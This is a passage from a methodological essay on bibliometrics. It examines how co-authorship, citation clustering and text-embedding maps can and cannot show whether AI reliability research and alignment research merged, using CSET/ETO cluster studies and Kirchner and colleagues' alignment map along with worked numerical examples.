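Shared employers also make co-authorship harder to interpret. Two colleagues may sign the same paper because they work in the same office, or because their company lists everyone who contributed to a project. In the Columbia network the large AI companies were fairly insular, and in the earlier period DeepMind employed both reliability and alignment researchers. A tie between two DeepMind researchers may reflect how the company organised its staff more than the relationship between the two fields.

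The invented network with 900 ties within reliability, 80 within alignment and 20 between the two, which had a ratio of 0.12, shows how much this could matter. Suppose 15 of the 20 cross ties are between colleagues at one company, which also has 20 ties within each field. Inside the company, 15 of 55 ties cross between fields, and the ratio is 0.55. Everywhere else has 880 ties within reliability, 60 within alignment and only 5 between them, which gives a ratio of 0.04. The two fields would be more than halfway to merging at that company and almost completely separate elsewhere.

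## What citation maps show

Citations may reveal contact between the fields that co-authorship networks miss. A verification researcher can cite an alignment paper without meeting the people who wrote it, whereas co-authors have to find each other, agree on a project and, often, work for the same employer. But a citation takes much less effort than a joint paper, so each one is weaker evidence.

To make a citation map, an analyst chooses a measure of how closely two papers are related, and an algorithm then sorts the papers into groups. Either step can determine whether reliability and alignment research look like one field.

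### Three ways to relate two papers

This example uses five invented papers. Paper A (2014) is about adversarial examples, and paper B (2016) is an alignment research agenda. Paper C (2017) verifies a neural network and cites A. Paper D (2018) is about learning rewards from human feedback and cites both A and B. Paper E (2019) is a survey that cites C and D.

*Direct citation* relates two papers if either cites the other. *Bibliographic coupling* counts the references that two papers share, and *co-citation* counts the later papers that cite both. *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (Waltman, Boyack and colleagues, 2019) sets cᵢⱼ to 1 if paper i cites paper j and to 0 otherwise. The coupling of i and j is then Σₖ cᵢₖcⱼₖ, and their co-citation is Σₖ cₖᵢcₖⱼ. In the example, seven of the ten possible pairs are related in at least one of these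 ways.

| Pair | Direct citation | Bibliographic coupling | Co-citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C and E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D and E | 1 | 0 | 0 |

C is a reliability paper and D is an alignment paper. Neither cites the other, so they are not related by direct citation. They are related by coupling because both cite A, and by co-citation because E cites both. Both relations can exist between papers whose authors have never heard of each other. The co-citation depends entirely on what E's author thought belonged in one survey.

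The measures also differ in timing. C and D share a reference from the day D appears in 2018, but they are not co-cited until E appears in 2019. Co-citation therefore leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out. Historians have the opposite problem, because a database downloaded today includes surveys from the 2020s that may co-cite two papers nobody connected in 2018. A study of 2014 to 2019 would have to discard every citation made after 2019, or it would partly measure later opinion about the period.

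Studies have reached three different conclusions about which citation measure works best. Waltman and colleagues found that bibliographic coupling gave more accurate clusters than co-citation or direct citation in cell biology, condensed-matter physics and economics, using the similarity of titles and abstracts as the standard. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, preferred direct citation because it was best at gathering the references of long review articles into few clusters. Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2024), in *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications*, tested how well each measure finds the papers in systematic reviews. Co-citation did best, though a combination of all three did better still. Each team used a different standard, and there may be no right answer, since nobody has a perfect classification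 of papers to compare with.

The largest maps tend to use direct citation, partly because it produces far fewer links. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) describes a database with about 600 million direct citations, compared with roughly 30 billion co-citation links and 100 billion coupling links.

Direct citation works less well over short periods, because many papers have no link to any other paper from the same few years. *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer* (van Eck and Waltman, 2017) left out 9,788 of 111,616 astronomy papers from 2003 to 2010 because they had no connection to the main network. Six years of alignment research would probably lose a larger share. Adding outside papers that have direct links to at least two papers in the corpus would reduce the loss. But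 it would also bring in older sources that both fields cite, such as Abbeel and Ng's research on demonstrations, and the fields would look closer because of work from before 2014.

### How clustering divides the papers

A clustering algorithm searches for the division of papers into clusters that has the highest score. In the version that Waltman and colleagues use, each pair of papers in the same cluster contributes its relatedness minus a fixed amount γ, the *resolution*. When relatedness is measured by direct citation, the score is the number of citation links inside clusters minus γ times the number of pairs inside clusters.

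Suppose three reliability papers are all linked to one another, three alignment papers are too, and two links cross between the fields. A single cluster of all six papers contains 8 links and 15 pairs, so it scores 8 − 15γ. Two clusters, one for each field, contain 6 links and 6 pairs in total, so they score 6 − 6γ. If γ is 0.1, the single cluster scores higher, 6.5 to 5.4, but if γ is 0.5, the two clusters score higher, 3 to 0.5.

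The result changes at γ = 2/9, or about 0.22. This is the density of links between the fields, since two of the nine possible pairs with one paper from each field are linked. Under this rule, joining two groups raises the score only if the density of links between them is greater than γ. Whether an analyst reports one cluster or two therefore depends on both this density and the value of γ the analyst chose.

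Growth can also separate fields. If both fields double in size and each paper has as many cross links as before, the fields share 4 links among 36 possible pairs, and the density drops to 0.11. Setting γ at 0.2 would merge the two small fields but separate the two larger ones, even though no researcher has changed their citing habits.

The choice of resolution makes a large difference on real data. Van Eck and Waltman clustered their remaining astronomy papers at four resolution settings and merged clusters below a minimum size.

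| Resolution | Clusters | Average papers per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 22 | 4,629 |
| 3 | 42 | 2,425 |
| 10 | 115 | 885 |
| 40 | 434 | 235 |

They say that no value is best in general and advise users to try several. The smaller clusters also don't fit neatly inside the larger ones, so a cluster from the most detailed division can overlap with more than one cluster from the next.

There are too many possible divisions to check them all, so algorithms search for a good one by moving papers between clusters. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) found that up to 16% of the clusters produced by Louvain, a popular algorithm, were disconnected in its experiments. In a disconnected cluster, some papers have no chain of links to the rest that stays within the cluster. Such a cluster could contain reliability and alignment papers with no citation path between them inside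 it. The paper's replacement for Louvain, the Leiden algorithm, guarantees connected clusters.

### A map of three areas of AI safety

The closest thing to a citation map of reliability and alignment research comes from ETO's parent, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes how CSET built its clusters. CSET took 55 million articles from four databases, with 1.4 billion direct citation links, and ran the Leiden algorithm at 20 resolutions. It kept the resolution whose average cluster size came closest to its target of several hundred papers. After CSET dissolved clusters with fewer than 50 papers and added articles it had left out at first, the map had 126,915 clusters and 104.9 million articles, covering all of science.

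The clusters were checked against 1.6 million review articles, on the assumption that a review usually covers one coherent topic. In test runs, only about 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Two papers in different clusters of this map may therefore still be closely related.

Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya searched this map for a CSET brief, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). The three areas were robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people. They took keywords from three overviews of the field, including the DeepMind post by Ortega and Maini, and looked for clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. They found 42 candidates and narrowed these to 13 by reading the titles of 20 to 30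 prominent papers in each. They then read random samples of titles and abstracts from the 13 and kept the clusters in which they judged at least 40% of papers relevant to their area. The final 8 clusters contain 15,197 papers.

| Area | Contents of the cluster | Papers | Relevant papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Almost entirely adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, hidden triggers, some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% |
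| Robustness | Testing and verification of learning systems, some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Methods for interpreting models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from and working with people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring rewards from behaviour, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
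| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two rows have two estimates because the brief's main text and appendix give different figures. Toner and Acharya chose sample sizes that gave a margin of about ten percentage points, so the difference between 62% and 59% is negligible. But 81% and 56% are too far apart for that margin to explain, and the brief doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both clusters pass the 40% threshold with either estimate. The three reward learning clusters would contain about 2,900 relevant papers using the main text's figures and about 2,550 using the appendix's.

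On the reliability side of the map, the cluster on adversarial examples is more than five times the size of the one on testing and verification. The map separates these two subjects even though *Reluplex* had already connected them in 2017 and most people would place them in the same body of research. Separate clusters are therefore weak evidence of separate fields, and a division between either subject and alignment is hardly surprising.

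No cluster on the list corresponds to safe reinforcement learning, and neither does any of the five that Toner and Acharya rejected in the last round. But their keywords included "safe exploration" and not "safe reinforcement learning", so they could have missed a cluster whose papers mostly use the second phrase. They also required half of a cluster's papers to be about AI, which would exclude a cluster made up mainly of control theory, where some of this work began. Or the papers may be scattered among general reinforcement learning clusters. "Verification" wasn't a keyword either, so the cluster on testing and verification presumably qualified because enough of its papers contained other keywords, such as "adversarial example".

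Reward learning is the area closest to alignment research, and all three of its clusters are part of research on how people and robots interact. Its three most cited works are a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper on the same approach, and a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell on inferring rewards from behaviour. Toner and Acharya thought reward learning might be "a more awkward fit" with AI safety than the other two areas. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it because goals are hard to specify, but much of the research seemed to be done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users. They also warned that some work on reward learning with deep neural networks might be in a cluster about ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which they would not have counted. Their count could therefore omit some alignment papers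 on learning rewards from human feedback.

The clusters also grew at different times. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014, then grew slowly from about 2015 and rapidly from around 2017, while reward learning already had a steady output in the early 2010s. The charts show no clear jump in alignment research's neighbouring literature at about the same time as the boom in adversarial examples, though they are too coarse to rule one out. Such a jump might be expected if alignment research had drawn its readers and authors mainly from that boom.

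### The placement of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Toner and Acharya noticed a ninth cluster while exploring the map and describe it in an appendix. Their main search had excluded it because fewer than half its papers were about AI by the map's classification. It has 1,268 papers on superintelligence, the philosophy of intelligence, public opinion about AI and futurism in general, along with a small amount of technical safety research. They judged 41% of it relevant to AI safety.

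*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the second most cited work in this cluster, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book that forecast that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. The third and fourth are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Amodei and colleagues had set their approach apart from that of a "futurist community", but by 2021 their paper was in the same citation cluster as the futurists' books.

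The agenda paper falls outside the robustness clusters, which is some evidence against a complete merger. If reliability researchers had adopted the agenda and cited it together with the main papers on adversarial examples, it might have ended up in one of those clusters. Its placement suggests that the paper belonged more to the literature on AI risk than to the technical literature it was meant to connect with.

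The evidence is weaker than it looks because the method assigns each paper to exactly one cluster. A paper cited equally often in both fields still goes in one cluster, and the description of the clusters then omits its links to the other. Van Eck and Waltman acknowledge a case for letting papers belong to several clusters, but say that overlapping clusters pose significant technical challenges.

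Cluster size also affects which cluster a bridging paper joins. Under the scoring rule with γ, adding a paper to a cluster raises the score by the number of its links to that cluster, minus γ times the cluster's size. Suppose γ is 0.02 and a paper has 200 links to the AI futures cluster and 250 to the much larger cluster on adversarial examples. Joining the first adds 200 − 0.02 × 1,268, or about 175. Joining the second adds 250 − 0.02 × 4,406, or about 162. The paper therefore goes in the AI futures cluster, even though it has more links to the other. CSET's map used a related score, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show why a paper's placement can't replace a count of who cited it.

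Toner and Acharya didn't publish such a count, either for *Concrete Problems* or for whole clusters. Their brief therefore supports only the conclusion that adversarial examples, verification, reward learning and general writing about AI risk had separate citation neighbourhoods in a map made before August 2021. Papers in different neighbourhoods could have cited each other often or almost never. The data also run past 2019. Robustness research grew quickly between 2018 and 2020, and citations from those later papers helped determine which clusters the earlier papers were placed in.

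A single research community could also produce separate clusters. The forecasting study *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, which uses the same kind of cluster, follows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in treating each one as a research problem rather than a group of researchers. A team that works on both network verification and reward hacking would therefore produce papers in two clusters.

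### Later versions of the map

CSET redrew its clusters in August 2021, before the brief came out, so Toner and Acharya listed the most similar new cluster for each old one. With this list, readers can trace some of the old clusters into a second CSET study, *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023). *Who Cares About Trust?* found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the papers used a term associated with trustworthy AI, such as "safety", "robustness" or "fairness". The successors of the clusters on adversarial examples and on testing and verification are both among the 18, still as separate clusters. The most common of these terms was "robustness" in the first and "safety" in the second.

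None of the 18 is mainly about alignment, reward learning or the future of AI. This is weak evidence about alignment research, because the search terms came from a US government framework for managing AI risks and did not include "alignment" or any similar term. Shared words are also poor evidence of a shared field. In the same study, AI papers that mention safety appeared in 9,120 clusters, those that mention robustness in 8,758, and those that mention reliability in 15,103.

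Verification and adversarial examples therefore remained in separate clusters after the map was redrawn once. It isn't clear whether *Concrete Problems* stayed in the same cluster as Kurzweil and Moravec, because Toner and Acharya matched clusters rather than individual papers, and no later study seems to report which cluster it was in. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which used a later version of the map, lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among its notable clusters of safety research. Again, none of these is centred on alignment, but ETO had selected them for being prominent and fast-growing.

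Newer versions of the map are harder to compare with earlier ones because, in December 2025, ETO began to group articles by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, the old method sometimes grouped articles with very different themes "simply because one happened to cite another". The current map has nearly 92,000 clusters, which do not correspond one-to-one to the earlier ones. If *Concrete Problems* now appears beside a paper on safe exploration, it may be because their abstracts use similar words.

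The current procedure may also make fields look further apart. ETO's *Documentation* for its research clusters explains that the algorithm runs five times with different random starting points. ETO then drops any citation link between two papers that shared a cluster in fewer than three runs, and clusters the papers again. This makes the clusters more stable, but it also removes many links between groups, and links between a reliability paper and an alignment paper would often be among them.

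No version of the map can show two fields merging over time. ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science describes it as a snapshot that does not capture "branching, budding, merging" or other large changes. New articles join existing clusters, which stay fixed until the next redrawing. To detect a merger, an analyst would have to build a separate map for each year from the citations that existed by then, and check that any change was larger than the variation between random runs. Rosvall and Bergstrom's work on neuroscience included such a check.

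Some of the necessary data became public in July 2026, when ETO released the papers in each of its clusters as an open dataset, according to its *Documentation* for that release. Anyone can use the dataset to look up the current neighbours of *Concrete Problems*, but the result would describe the literature of the mid-2020s.

### What a citation means

Every map described so far treats all citations alike. Rahkovsky and colleagues interpret a citation as a researcher's statement that they are using or otherwise building on earlier ideas, methods or results. Many citations fit this description, but many others don't, because a researcher may cite a famous paper to show that a topic matters, to satisfy a reviewer, or because everyone else cites it.

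*Mind Children*, in the AI futures cluster, is a likely example. The book is best known for Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than perception and movement, while the reverse is true for people. Toner and Acharya think many papers cited the book only to mention the paradox. If so, it may have become a landmark of the cluster through citations from people with no interest in its main argument, which is about the distant future of robots.

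A robustness paper might cite *Concrete Problems* once in the same way, to support the statement that AI systems should be safe. That citation would be as consistent with borrowed vocabulary as with a merger.

Researchers tell such cases apart by reading the passage around each citation and classifying its purpose. Typical categories are background, use of a method or data set, extension of earlier work, comparison and disagreement. Use and extension matter most for judging whether the fields merged. For example, a verification paper draws on alignment research if it proves a property of a learned reward function, but not if it only mentions reward hacking as background.

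Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified whole papers in a similar way in their study of AI ethics and AI safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field, from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means the paper never mentions the other field, 2 means it names or cites it only in passing, 3 means it discusses the other field's positions, and 4 means those positions, or the relationship between the fields, are its central topic. Another scale measured integration, from working entirely within one field to building a joint framework that serves both.

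They used the two scores to sort the papers and classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, they classed 72 as coexistence (acknowledging the other field while pursuing a separate agenda), 59 as bridging the two fields and 32 as confrontation. The percentages can't be applied to reliability and alignment, because the study covers a different pair of fields and includes papers up to July 2025, but the scales could be. For instance, Leike and colleagues' passing citation of Szegedy's work would match the description of level 2.

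A researcher studying only *Concrete Problems* could start by reading a random sample of 200 papers from before 2020 that cite it, and recording each paper's field and the purpose of the citation. This would reveal more about how reliability researchers used the agenda than the position of *Concrete Problems* on any citation map.

Even a careful classification would miss contact that left no citations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate fields may rediscover each other's concepts and tools without citing them. Conversely, ETO notes that researchers may be more likely to cite people in their own professional network, so if reliability and alignment researchers met at workshops in 2018 and 2019, they could have cited each other more even if the content of their work stayed the same.

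### Direction and field size

None of the three measures records the direction of citations. In the five-paper example, the alignment paper D cites the reliability paper A, and no reliability paper cites an alignment paper. Direct citation would record the same link between D and A if A had cited D instead.

The direction of citations is essential to judging whether the two fields merged. If alignment papers cited reliability papers much more than the reverse, the most likely explanation would be that alignment researchers were borrowing established methods for their own purposes. Substantive citations in both directions would fit a merger better. If reliability papers made 90 citations to alignment papers, but 80 were courtesies in opening remarks, only 10 would be substantive.

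Recruitment could produce the same one-way pattern as borrowing, because people who move into alignment are likely to keep citing their old field. An analyst could check for this by removing alignment papers with an author who had previously published on reliability. If the remaining papers still cited reliability research heavily, its methods would have spread beyond the people who moved from that field.

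For each cluster, ETO records which other clusters cite it most often and which it cites most often. Toner and Acharya's brief doesn't include these figures, so this test has not been done for their clusters.

Rahkovsky and colleagues measure the strength of the connection between clusters X and Y by dividing the number of links between them by all of X's links to other clusters. Suppose that an alignment cluster has 1,000 external links, a reliability cluster has 10,000, and 200 links join the two. The strength is 20% from the alignment side and 2% from the reliability side, because the reliability cluster has ten times as many external links. All 200 links might be citations from reliability papers to alignment papers, so the difference doesn't show that alignment research depends more on reliability research than the reverse.

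Raw citation counts are hard to compare when clusters differ in size. If an alignment cluster cited the 4,406 papers on adversarial examples 88 times and the 781 papers on testing and verification 30 times, adversarial examples would appear to be its main connection to reliability research. But the cluster would have made 0.020 citations per paper on adversarial examples and 0.038 per paper on testing and verification, almost twice the rate.

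As fields grow, we should expect more citations between them by chance, just as with joint papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates, using a very broad definition of AI safety, that the field's annual output grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023. To correct for growth, the share of one field's references that go to the other is divided by the other field's share of the papers available to cite. This is calculated separately for each direction.

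This correction assumes that papers of the same age are about equally likely to be cited, which is far from true in robustness research. By the time of the brief, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had more than 6,000 citations. A few papers like this could account for most citations from alignment to reliability, and authors may cite them as standard examples of fragile networks without reading much else in the field. Repeating the calculation without the ten most cited papers on each side would show whether alignment researchers were following reliability research or only its best-known results.

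## What similarity of text shows

Joint papers and citations both require researchers to know of each other's work. But two groups can study the same problem without knowing of each other, and their papers would then be similar despite having no citations between them. A program can measure this similarity across thousands of papers, and one team has done so for alignment research.

### From an abstract to a point on a map

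A *text embedding* turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, converts a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. These can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the closer two papers' points are, the more similar the papers are by this measure.

SPECTER learned its coordinates from citations. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, started with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific writing, and trained it further on sets of three papers: a paper Q, a paper P that Q cites, and a paper N that Q does not cite. If d is the straight-line distance between two papers' points, the penalty for each set is

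max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + 1, 0).

The penalty is zero only if the cited paper is at least 1 unit closer to Q than the uncited one. If the cited paper is 3 units away and the uncited one is 2.5, the penalty is 1.5, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Cohan and colleagues used about 684,000 of these sets.

Most of the uncited papers were chosen at random, but two in five were harder cases, which Q doesn't cite but one of Q's references does. In the earlier example of five invented papers, survey E cites C, and C cites A, but E does not cite A. The model could therefore learn to place A further from E than C is, even though a chain of citations connects A to E.

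Points in 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly, so researchers usually project them onto a flat map. A common method, UMAP, is designed to keep each paper near its closest neighbours. It distorts longer distances to do this, so a wide gap between two groups on the map is not a reliable measure of how different they are.

Analysts often use *k-means* to sort the papers into groups. They choose the number of groups, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns each paper to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It always returns k groups, even if there are no gaps between them. If 1,000 papers were spread evenly along a line, k-means with k = 5 would cut the line into five stretches of about 200 papers each.

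### Five groups of alignment research

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, applied these methods to 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They chose five groups after checking how closely the papers fitted around the group centres for different values of k, and they acknowledge that this choice is partly subjective. They named each group based on its most prolific authors and checked the name against its most common words.

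| Group | Articles | Subject | Most prolific authors (articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29), Russell (23), Armstrong (22) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94), Wentworth (57), "Diffractor" (44) |
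| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14), Christiano (13), Kohli (11) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11), Clark (10), Armstrong (9) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people want and stopping systems from acting against it | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29), Ngo (25), Shah (25) |

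The five groups contain 3,201 articles, 356 more than the 2,845 that Kirchner and colleagues say they analysed, and they don't explain the difference.

Agent alignment and tool alignment appeared mostly on arXiv, and the other three groups mostly on the forum. Kirchner and colleagues describe this as a division between applied and theoretical research. Their map shows no sharp border between papers and posts. Some of the separation may also come from format, since the opening paragraphs of a forum post rarely read like an abstract, even on the same subject.

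The data run to March 2022. Between 2017 and 2022, the number of articles published each year grew from fewer than 20 to more than 400, so much of the map covers research done after 2019. To study the earlier period, an analyst would have to remove the later articles and regroup the rest.

### Robot-learning researchers in the alignment corpus

Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who head the agent alignment group, are Berkeley researchers best known for work on robots that learn. The tool alignment group includes Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Hendrycks, who have both studied robustness, and Pushmeet Kohli, whose work at DeepMind included verification. This could easily look like a merger, because reliability researchers and researchers in closely related fields are among the most productive authors in alignment.

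Levine's 55 articles show only that Kirchner and colleagues counted them as alignment research. To compile their list, they began with Riedel and Deibel's database, which selects papers by the concern that motivated them. They added papers from two other bibliographies, from the Alignment Newsletter (which summarises research for people in the field) and from their own reading, and left out any they judged not to be about alignment. A paper on robots could therefore have reached them because a newsletter editor thought alignment researchers would find it useful. That would be evidence that alignment researchers read about robot learning, but not that robot-learning researchers had taken up alignment.

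Affiliation may have helped too. Riedel and Deibel found some papers through lists kept by organisations that work on AI safety, and only a few of those lists were limited to safety research. Abbeel, Dragan and Russell all belonged to one of these organisations, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Riedel and Deibel still had to judge each paper's motive, but they were more likely to come across a robotics paper from Berkeley than a similar one from a laboratory with no connection to alignment.

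Hendrycks's place near the top of the tool alignment group also depended on a borderline decision. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen. One of the compilers, writing for Riedel and Deibel's project, added them but called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline", because the work would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. The compiler expected a review the following year to remove them. A stricter decision could have changed which authors ranked highest in the group, even if their research had been the same.

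Outsiders find this inclusion rule hard to apply. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers the written rule and 50 sorted examples, then asked them to sort 100 more items. The researchers scored the most common answer among five workers against the database's label using F1, which combines precision and recall. A perfect score is 1, and always giving the more common label scored 0.344. The workers scored 0.609 and the language model GPT-3 scored 0.656. Alignment researchers would probably have agreed with the compilers more often, but partly because they knew which authors belonged to the field.

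The bigger problem is that the map has no separate set of reliability papers. A test for merging would add reliability papers from 2014 to 2019, chosen by topic, and check whether alignment papers mixed with them or stayed apart. It could also compare Levine's papers on the list with those left off it. If their texts were indistinguishable, Levine's place on the map would mostly reflect how the compilers found or judged the papers.

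### Telling alignment papers from the papers they cite

Kirchner and colleagues made one comparison with other AI research, using 1,679 arXiv papers that the 707 alignment papers cited but that were not on the alignment list. They trained a *logistic regression* on 80% of the papers and tested it on the other 20%. A logistic regression multiplies each of a paper's 768 numbers by a weight and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

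The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75, which means it has a 75% chance of scoring a random alignment paper higher than a random cited paper. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The test set had about 141 alignment papers and 336 cited papers.

Kirchner and colleagues call this good performance, and it may be good enough for suggesting papers to read. But it shows little about reliability research, because the cited papers include anything an alignment paper might refer to, such as a new method for playing games or recognising images.

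The overall AUC could be about 0.75 whether the abstracts of reliability and alignment papers were indistinguishable or hardly overlapped. Suppose a fifth of the cited papers are on reliability. If the classifier can't tell these from alignment papers (an AUC of 0.50) but scores 0.81 on the rest, the overall AUC is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.75. It is also 0.75 if the classifier scores 0.95 on reliability papers and 0.70 on the rest.

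Even an AUC of 0.75 for alignment against reliability alone would be consistent with several histories. If the two fields were still merging, newer papers would be mixed together and older ones would be separate. Researchers who moved into alignment might keep writing much as they did in their old field, which would also make the texts overlap. Two fields that grew in parallel would overlap because both involve neural networks, rewards and policies.

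A steady fall in the AUC from year to year would mean that the two sets of abstracts were becoming harder to tell apart. An analyst could then remove alignment papers by anyone who had previously published on reliability. If the remaining alignment papers were as easy to identify in 2019 as in 2014, recruitment would be the most likely reason for the overlap.

### The false fall after 2019

Kirchner and colleagues built the classifier because their data looked wrong. In it, alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while posts on the Alignment Forum kept increasing.

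They suspected that the list was incomplete, since it was based on a 2020 collection to which they had added later papers by hand. Riedel and Deibel, whose own database showed a smaller drop, suggested two reasons why recent papers might be missing. Researchers may not yet have told their organisations about new papers, which would keep them off the organisations' lists. Review articles, another of their sources, can't include papers written after the review.

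Kirchner and colleagues then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and accepted those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number, and the fall disappeared. With the new papers included, output on arXiv rose about as fast as output on the forum.

The corrected figures may be too high, however. If a collection of 40,000 papers included 1,000 on alignment, and a classifier accepted half of those and 5% of the others, it would accept 500 alignment papers and 1,950 others. Only about a fifth of the accepted papers would be on alignment, and the total would mostly follow the growth of AI research in general. Kirchner and colleagues checked that their classifier rejected papers on quantum physics, but that is much easier than rejecting other AI papers. They don't report what share of the 4,621 papers was about alignment.

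The false fall could easily mislead anyone who checks what happened after 2019, when this study ends. The missing papers were on arXiv, where most of the agent alignment and tool alignment research appeared. With the original list, alignment would seem to turn towards theory after 2019, as if the robotics and robustness researchers had left.

### Text similarity that depends on citations

If a SPECTER text map and a citation map both put two fields close together, the text map is not independent evidence, because SPECTER was trained on citations. When it places a new paper, its only input is the title and abstract, but it has learned what kinds of text tend to appear in papers that cite each other.

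Cohan and colleagues tested how much difference this training makes. In one test, a model assigned papers to 19 broad fields. In another, it was given a paper and 30 candidates, up to five of which the paper cited, and had to rank the cited ones first. Scores are out of 100, and random ranking scored about 25 on the second test.

| Model | Trained on citations? | Assigning papers to fields | Ranking cited papers first |
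|---|---|---|---|
| SciBERT | No | 79.7 | 48.3 |
| Sentence-BERT | No | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| SPECTER | Yes | 82.0 | 88.3 |

Training on citations greatly improved the ranking of cited papers but hardly affected sorting by field. An analyst who wanted evidence from text alone could therefore use Sentence-BERT, perhaps without losing much accuracy. The loss could be larger for closely related subjects. Sentence-BERT scored 69.1 at sorting medical papers into 11 disease classes, while SPECTER, which was trained on citations, scored 86.4. Separating reliability research from alignment research may be more like separating two diseases than two broad fields.

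SPECTER's training on citations also weakens one argument for the five groups. Kirchner and colleagues point out that different people dominate different groups even though the embedding did not include authors' names, and they take this as a sign that the groups are real. But researchers often cite themselves and their colleagues, so SPECTER may have learned to place co-authors' papers together based on the kind of language they use.

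Citation training may have had the opposite effect on the classifier. The classifier had to separate alignment papers from the papers they cite, and SPECTER was trained to place citing and cited papers close together. Without that training, the two sets might have been easier to tell apart, with an AUC above 0.75.

### Maps based on the same lists

Several maps of the field share sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Kirchner and colleagues took their first list of papers from *AI Safety Papers*, a website for browsing Riedel and Deibel's database. In their test, Alex and colleagues treated labels from the same database as the correct answers.

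The additions to Kirchner and colleagues' list are also connected to other studies. One of the two extra bibliographies is by Krakovna, whose count of workshop papers used DeepMind's 2018 division of the field. Toner and Acharya took some of their keywords from the same division. The other bibliography is by Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer whom Riedel and Deibel thank for feedback on their database. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started from a different collection, but they used *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to help decide which laboratories and researchers to add.

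If the compilers of these lists rarely read work by university verification groups, every map based on the lists will show verification as marginal to alignment, so three such maps would not be three independent findings. CSET's citation map is more independent because its clusters did not depend on a list of safety papers.

### The same word for different problems

Reliability and alignment researchers both use the word "safety", but often for different things. In García and Fernández's helicopter example, safety means that the helicopter doesn't crash while it learns. The safe reinforcement learning cluster on Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map of terms has the same focus, "the safe control of agents under constraints" in uncertain and changing environments.

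Alex and colleagues gave their crowd workers a rule that defines safety differently, based on concern about transformative AI. The rule generally excludes articles on the safety of self-driving cars but includes articles on the foundations of decision theory for very general AI. García and Fernández would count a method for keeping a car in its lane while it learns to drive as safety research, but it probably would not qualify under this rule. A theorem about how an ideal agent should choose between actions could qualify even if it involved no constraints or accidents.

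A rise in the number of reliability papers that mention "safety" may therefore reflect only borrowed vocabulary. The word "alignment" is just as ambiguous. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who studied AI ethics and AI safety, note that papers in the two fields often use shared terms in unrelated senses. One of their examples is about the alignment of gradients during training, and another is about how closely a model's decisions match people's.

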